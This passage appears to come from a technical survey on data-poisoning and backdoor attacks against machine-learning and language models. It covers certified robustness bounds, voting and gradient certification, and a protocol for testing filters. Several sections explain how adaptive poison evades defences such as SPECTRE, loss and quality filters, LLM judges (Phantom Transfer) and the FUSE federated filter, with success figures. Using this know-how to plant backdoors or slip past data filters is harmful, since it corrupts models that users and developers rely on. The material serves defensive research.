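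For an exact bell curve, the theoretical limit on error is lower, at order ε. But Pensia (2024), in *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation*, cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can beat ε√(log(1/ε)) under strong contamination. Computing the variance in every direction normally takes a table of d² numbers. If only a few entries of the true mean differ from zero, Pensia's algorithm reduces the running time from d² to nearly d^1.62, ignoring other factors, but needs more data.

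These filters also tolerate some distortion of the benign items. In *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, Pittas and Pensia (2024) let the attacker shift every benign item as well, as long as the average shift in any direction is at most ρ. They proved that any algorithm that relies only on stability still works, with an error of order δ + ρ, once the developer raises its tolerance to match. The proof shows that a large stable subset always remains, even though a few large shifts can make the variance huge while keeping the average shift small.

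### From averages to trained models

Training also depends on averages, since each step moves the model along the average of the items' gradients (the changes that would best reduce its error on each item). Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a robust average can replace the plain one. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis's algorithm alternates between fitting a model and filtering items by their gradients until the filter discards nothing. For some regression models used in economics, they proved that the error in the fitted parameters is at most on the order of √ε. Their assumptions rule out problems in which very different parameters fit the clean data about equally well, so the result doesn't apply to large neural networks.

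Steinhardt and colleagues instead took an ordinary filter and calculated how much harm an attack could do while still passing it. Their certificate applies when a developer discards everything outside a fixed region F and then trains a classifier by minimising a convex loss on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds εn items to n clean ones, so 30% poison (ε = 0.3) means 30 poisoned items for every 100 clean ones, or 23% of the total.

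The derivation starts from the loss on new data and replaces it with quantities that are easier to bound:

1. The loss on new data is approximately the loss on the clean training data. This is the first approximation, and it requires enough data and a model that doesn't overfit.
2. The loss on the clean training data is at most the loss on the clean data plus the loss on the poison that passes the filter, because losses are never negative.
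3. The filter discards some clean items, but the calculation treats the model as if it had trained on all of them. This is the second approximation.

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other model w. For a fixed w, the worst attack puts all the poison at the single permitted point where w has its highest loss. Every w therefore gives an upper limit on the damage:

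U(w) = (average loss of w on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of w on any point in F).

For example, if some model has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in F, then with 30% poison U is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the two approximations hold, no attack that passes the filter can push the trained model's loss above 0.08. The loss in these experiments is at least 1 for every misclassified item, so the error rate can't exceed 8%.

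To find a low U, the algorithm repeatedly finds the worst permitted point for the current model and adjusts the model to reduce its loss there. The points it finds form an actual attack. For a convex loss, this attack's damage approaches the upper limit as the dataset grows, so the developer learns both how much damage is possible and roughly how an attacker would cause it.

### Certified errors, and a filter fitted to poison

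Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to a filter that combines the sphere and slab scores, both computed from the true class averages. With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and at most 10% on Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

The IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack, with 3% poison raising the error from 12% to 23%. The dataset has 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the averages of the two classes are close together. This gives an attacker many ways to stay within the permitted region and still change the classifier. The 23% comes from one attack rather than from the upper limit, so the worst case may be higher.

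When the filter had to estimate the class averages from data with 30% poison, an attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker put most of the poison at one point, which shifted the estimated average and rotated the slab until it included points far outside the original region. With 5% poison or less, both image datasets were still safe.

The certificate is a tool for designing filters, because computing it requires clean data, which a developer facing a real attack doesn't have. The second approximation may also be less reliable when the thresholds are strict. The thresholds shown for MNIST-1-7 and IMDB were set at the 70th percentile of the clean data, and a filter that discards that many clean items may change the model noticeably even without an attack. The upper limit doesn't hold for non-convex losses, as in neural networks, because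 an attacker might steer training into a bad solution that it can't leave.

### What a bound on the average leaves out

A backdoor can work without changing any of these averages much. In the earlier example, 250 of the corpus's 100 million documents are poisoned. If the document vectors have 10,000 numbers, the poisoned documents could lie 63 standard deviations out in a shared direction, yet add only 1% to the variance in that direction and move the average by 0.00016 standard deviations. The randomised filter would correctly classify the average as safe and keep all 250, which were enough for the backdoor of Souly and colleagues.

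Average test loss can also miss a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one of every million test inputs, a backdoor that works every time adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that for some simple classifiers, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. These classifiers have more features than ordinary data uses. In a spam filter, for example, an unused feature might be a special character that never appears in ordinary email. The attacker adds the character to spam messages and labels them "not spam". The filter can then learn to accept messages containing the character without losing accuracy on ordinary email.

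Manoj and Blum call the number of such extra rules a classifier can learn its memorization capacity. Within their framework, a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker. The capacity is zero, for example, for certain linear classifiers when clean data fills the whole input space, because the attacker has no unused region in which to hide a rule.

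### Robust learning implies filtering

Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain conditions, training a classifier to ignore triggers is no easier than filtering out the poisoned data. They measure a classifier by its robust loss, the share of examples it gets wrong if an attacker may add any permitted trigger to each one. In backdoor filtering, the developer has to find a subset of the training data such that minimising the robust loss on it produces a classifier with a low robust loss on new data. In robust generalisation, the developer may use any method to produce such a classifier.

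If the malicious share is at most a third, a filter that keeps nearly all the clean examples, and leaves a dataset on which some classifier has a low robust loss, can be used to learn a robust classifier. Conversely, a learning method that works when the malicious share is 2α, where α is at most a sixth, can be used to filter datasets with a malicious share of α. Intuitively, a classifier that ignores triggers will disagree with the false labels on backdoored examples, which makes those examples detectable. The equivalence is only approximate because of the factor of two between the shares, which Manoj and Blum attribute to their method of proof.

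The filter in this result only has to catch enough backdoored examples for robust training to succeed. But the developer has to know the set of possible triggers, and the triggers must not change an example's correct label. Minimising the robust loss can also be computationally infeasible. The theorem covers classifiers with mislabelled examples, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model trained on ordinary-looking prose containing a backdoor.

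### Certified training

Some recent methods guarantee individual predictions, which is closer to what a defence against backdoors needs. A common approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. A poisoned item can affect only the model trained on its part. If the winning answer leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, an attacker who changes k items cannot overturn it, because each item can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

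*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this to models that write text. For text, a guarantee that no word will change is often stricter than necessary, so the paper also certifies that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 61 votes for the winner, 29 for the runner-up and 10 for a harmful token. The winner is guaranteed to stay ahead if the attacker changes up to 15 items. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to move 26 votes to it from the winner, so changing 25 items isn't enough.

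This method certified the tool calls of an AI agent against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every model has to run for each token when the system is in use.

These guarantees are stated as a number of poisoned items rather than a share, so they can be compared directly with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining. Withstanding 250 documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. Each would train on about 0.2% of the corpus, which would probably make it far too weak to be useful. The approach is more practical for fine-tuning, because the datasets are small and the models already have most of their abilities.

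In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the data and add random noise to the examples. Most samples contain few poisoned examples, and the noise masks small changes to those that remain. On a task with handwritten ones and sevens, they could guarantee a correct answer for over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images were poisoned and the attacker could also add a trigger to the test image. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could give no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

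But Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for this and limited how far the attacker could alter each image. In a related test on all ten digits, without triggers, doubling that limit removed nearly all the benefit of the noise, so most of the protection then came from sampling.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also makes it possible to certify a single model trained in the usual way. For each parameter, the method calculates a range that must contain its value, whatever an attacker with a given budget does to the data. If poison could leave a parameter anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 after one training step, the calculation for the next step has to allow for every starting value in that range. Every guarantee the method gives is valid, but the ranges can become so wide that it fails to certify a safe model.

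*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, so the bound is exact. So far this works only for small linear models, and each result holds for only one random starting point and one order of the training data.

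A developer could combine a filter with voting and keep the voting guarantee if the filter's score and threshold are fixed in advance. Each poisoned document then still affects at most one model, and only those that pass the filter count toward the k poisoned documents that the vote can withstand. If the filter is instead fitted to the whole dataset, a single poisoned document might change which benign documents the filter discards in every part, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

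## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

A measured false acceptance rate applies only to the attacks in the test. An attacker who knows the filter will look for a different attack, so the rate in deployment can be many times higher. The false rejection rate can also rise if the attacker can influence the data the filter learns from.

### Poison designed to pass five filters

Koh and colleagues found that their five filters stopped every existing attack they tried, none of which had been designed with a filter in mind. They then built three attacks that took the filters into account. Each filter discarded the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. With the filters in place, the error rate of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam-detection emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews.

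The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers know. But the attacks took little computation. One took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach 17% error on Enron, so a developer with a similar classifier can easily run it.

The attacks broke two assumptions. One was that poisoned items are isolated outliers, which the nearest-neighbour, low-rank and training-loss filters rely on. Koh and colleagues put all the poison at a few points, and proved that for common two-class linear classifiers, poison at two distinct points can do as much damage as any attack that spreads it over more points.

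Copies of a poisoned review can defeat the low-rank score as well as the nearest-neighbour score. Suppose 1,000 benign reviews each use "excellent" twice and "recommend" twice, giving a total squared length of 8,000. Koh and colleagues' version of the score keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared length. A single poisoned review that uses some third word ten times adds 100, or about 1% of the new total, so the filter leaves out its direction and the review gets a high score of 10. Thirty copies add 3,000, or 27% of the new total, so the filter has to keep their direction and every copy scores zero.

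Copying poisoned points does little to weaken the centroid and slab filters, since 3% of the data barely moves a class average. These filters assume that an item has to lie outside the permitted region to do much harm. The attacks searched inside the region for the most harmful points and found enough to do much harm. To pass the training-loss filter, the attacker can first pick a bad classifier that still fits the clean data fairly well, then add poison that the classifier also fits.

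### Suppressing the separation

The spectral filter assumes that a trigger gives poisoned images a common signal in the model's late layers. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this for six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 and then designed two attacks that suppress the signal. One blends a faint pattern into the whole image, and the other adds small patches. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, and SPECTRE is the spectral filter that rescales the data first:

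| | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison removed by the spectral filter | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success without a filter | 89.0% to 99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8% to 7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE's FAR rose from at most 3.6% to at least 93.1%, while its FRR stayed at or below 0.5%, so a developer who monitored only the amount of discarded data would not have noticed the rise in FAR.

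The adaptive attacks made the model's predictions depend on both the trigger and the rest of the image, instead of the trigger alone, and they varied the trigger so that the poisoned images didn't form a tight group. Using less poison was not enough, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the ordinary blended poison when there were only 50 poisoned images.

Qi and colleagues also used labels marking which images were clean and which were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best divides them. The two groups were much closer together than in the ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed, so a filter using this boundary could do somewhat better than the ones they tested. But finding the boundary requires labelled examples of the attack, which a developer facing a new attack doesn't have.

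### Filters for language-model data

Some poison already on the web passes common filters without being tailored to them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, 66.5% of the code documents contained errors such as invented functions or broken logic. The public cleaning pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of code models, accepted 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. For another tool, which traps crawlers in endless generated pages, a trivial formatting change raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

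A quality classifier from DCLM, an open training corpus, kept 42.6% of the poisoned text but only 11.2% of raw web pages. If the raw pages are all benign, its FAR and FRR add up to about 131%, compared with 100% for discarding documents at random, and it nearly quadruples the poison's share of the data. The classifier selects well-written documents, and this poison is well written. None of these pipelines was meant to stop attacks, so the result is mainly a reason not to count them as a defence.

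The training-loss score has also failed on a language model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poison that teaches a model to refuse requests on chosen topics. Discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random removal would. This is probably because the model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples weren't hard to fit.

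The attack that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer* is the hardest case so far for filters that inspect the data. They instructed one language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to tens of thousands of everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. One remaining answer, to a question about what an API is, was "A software intermediary". Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

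Draganov and colleagues gave one filter, a language model that judges each example, a full description of the attack and its target. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poison, depending on the target. No filter in that comparison caught more than 6%, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger word. GPT-4.1 trained on the data left by the fully informed filter named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% after random removal. Having another model rewrite every answer helped more in some cases, but didn't reliably stop the attack.

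The detection rates are low partly because the attackers had already used the same judge model to discard any example it flagged. An adaptive attacker can do this too, so the experiment is a good test against one. It is a less fair test of the spectral filter and SPECTRE, which also failed. Those filters look for a poisoned minority, and here the entire dataset was poisoned.

The attack's strength also depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas the gibberish backdoor's depended on their number. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attacker must therefore supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, so limiting how much data comes from any one supplier may be a better defence than reading the examples.

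Attackers can also aim to cause false rejections. *Rapid Poison* (2026) covers attacks on the training data of a detector for harmful requests. In one experiment, the poisoned detector flagged every coding request from a standard benchmark but no general requests. An FRR averaged over ordinary traffic would barely show this. Any filter that learns from suspect data is open to the same attack, so an FRR measured before the attack can't be assumed to hold afterwards.

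### An attack at the edge of a theorem

When a filter has a proof, a tester can use the proof's assumptions to decide where to attack. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter for federated learning makes no mistakes under certain conditions, then attacks the filter under conditions the proof doesn't cover.

FUSE is for a kind of federated learning that gives more weight to participants whose data the model handles badly. A participant with loss F and ordinary update Δ sends

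u = F^q · Δ,

where a higher q favours struggling participants more. Honest updates can therefore be large, and a filter that discards large updates would silence the participants that this method is meant to help.

The server has a few trusted examples of each class, 20 in the main experiments, and computes a reference update from each class. For each submission, it finds the closest weighted sum of reference updates, using only nonnegative weights. L is the sum of the weights, which measures the submission's size, and D is the share of the submission's squared length that remains after subtracting the weighted sum. The server first discards submissions whose L is more than κ times the median, and then those with the highest D, until it has discarded f in total.

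The theorem assumes an honest majority, reference updates that are not combinations of each other, and an f that equals the true number of Byzantine submissions. Suppose every honest L is within a factor ρ of the honest median, and κ is greater than ρ². FUSE then removes exactly the Byzantine submissions if each of them meets at least one of these conditions:

- its L is more than κρ times the honest median;
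- its D is higher than that of every honest submission.

With ρ = 1.5 and κ = 2.5, for example, the size test is certain to catch only submissions larger than 3.75 times the honest median.

An attacker can avoid both conditions by sending a harmful mixture of the reference updates at a plausible size. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the final accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%, compared with 73.9% under the worst of seven standard attacks. The damage was greater midway through training, when accuracy was between 13% and 21% instead of 54%.

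On the image tasks, FUSE checks only the last layer of each update, to which the theorem also applies. A second attack exploited this by sending normal values for that layer and harmful ones for the others, which made training collapse on all three image datasets. On handwritten digits, the filter caught 29% of the Byzantine submissions and rejected 28% of the honest ones, so it did no better than chance.

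Sun and colleagues also tested cases where the server assumed the wrong number of attackers. When it assumed four but all ten participants were honest, it rejected 40% of honest submissions every round. Accuracy hardly changed on handwritten digits, but fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10. When the server assumed two attackers but there were four, the worst-case accuracy on digits fell from 92.4% to 81.9%.

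### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders reply that poison has to change the model, and that hiding it makes it weaker. *TraceGuard* uses this idea in its filter. A small group of poisoned items has to push the model in the same direction to have any effect, so the filter looks for patterns that many captioned images share. Over 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data.

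Changing poisoned data to evade a filter can also weaken the attack. In one test, attackers who knew the filter changed both images and captions, which reduced the share of poison removed to 1% but also lowered the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. In *CleanBase*, making the malicious documents less alike lowered one attack's success rate from 90% to 60% before any filtering.

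In another *TraceGuard* test, rewording the captions cut the share of poison removed to 12.7% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Qi and colleagues' results are much worse for the defender. Their blended attack succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary version before filtering, but after SPECTRE it succeeded 69.0% of the time, against 5.7% for the ordinary version. Their patch attack was almost as successful before filtering as its ordinary version. An attacker will accept a weaker attack if more of the poison survives filtering, so success after filtering is the number to compare.

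Adding more poison to make up for lost strength can expose the attack. Qi and colleagues' attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on attacks against RAG systems, similarly suggests that too many malicious documents form a dense cluster that a filter can find. The need to evade a filter therefore limits some attackers, but how much depends on the filter and the attack, so a developer has to measure it.

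### A test protocol

These results suggest testing a filter in five steps:

1. Fix the score and the threshold before looking at the test data.
2. Report FAR at several low values of FRR.
3. Include attacks designed to pass this particular filter.
4. Retrain on the filtered data and measure the harm.
5. Vary the true malicious share, including zero, without telling the filter.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes a filter look better than it is. A filter with a true FAR of 1% has a 5% chance of catching all 300 test poisons by luck. If a developer tries 20 thresholds that each have this FAR, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one catches all 300.

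Reporting FAR at only one FRR can hide how quickly FAR rises as FRR is lowered. For the two bell curves 3 standard deviations apart, FAR is 9% at an FRR of 5%, 25% at 1% and 54% at 0.1%. At those FRRs, the filter would discard 5 million, 1 million and 100,000 benign documents from a corpus of 100 million. The benign test data should also have the same mix of sources as the real data. On poison-free data, the *TraceGuard* filter discarded 5% to 10% of the data when run on single collections, but 20% when run on a mixture of them.

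For attacks built against the filter, the tester should first check that the poison passes it. Otherwise, a failed attack may only mean that the tester's evasion was poor. Mohanty and colleagues scored every adaptive document with the filter's own scorer and stopped the run unless all of them fell below the threshold. Their attack was simple, changing two formatting choices and needing no optimisation.

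Retraining is necessary because FAR doesn't reliably indicate how much harm the accepted poison does. In one *TraceGuard* test, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In the test where evading the filter weakened the attack, the filter missed 99% of the poison, but the poison did little harm. Comparing the retrained model with one trained after discarding the same number of items at random shows whether the filter's choice of items mattered.

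The tester knows which trigger to try, having planted the poison, but a developer checking a finished model for an unknown backdoor does not. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, along with clean models for comparison, to test ways of finding the trigger. Three methods that search for it by optimisation never recovered it. Trying candidates from a list of about 24,000 worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Inspecting a model after training is therefore no substitute for measuring the filter's FAR beforehand.

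The true malicious share matters because a filter can fail at the low shares a real attacker is likely to use. The *TraceGuard* filter worked with 20% poison in one attack but missed the poison at all four non-zero shares tested below 5%. Testing at a share of zero shows how much harm the filter does when nobody is attacking, which may be most of the time.

### How many test items are enough

Suppose the filter catches all of n test poisons. If its true FAR is p and the results are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Values of p for which that chance is below 5% are ruled out with 95% confidence, so the upper limit on FAR is

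p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the filter catches all n = 300 test poisons, the limit is 1.0%. One miss raises it to about 1.6%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 test poisons with no misses.

The error budget determines how many are needed. If 100 surviving documents are harmless, as in the gibberish experiment:

| Poisoned documents inserted | Highest tolerable FAR | Test poisons needed, with no misses |
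|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | 6 |
| 2,500 | 4% | 74 |
| 25,000 | 0.4% | 748 |

These numbers are small enough that getting independent test documents is usually harder than getting enough of them. If 300 test documents come from ten templates and the filter treats all documents from one template alike, the test has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26% rather than 1%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Testing SPECTRE on thousands more images from the six ordinary attacks would have given a very precise estimate of its FAR on those attacks, which was below 4%, but would not have predicted its FAR on the two adaptive attacks, which got at least 93% of their poison through.
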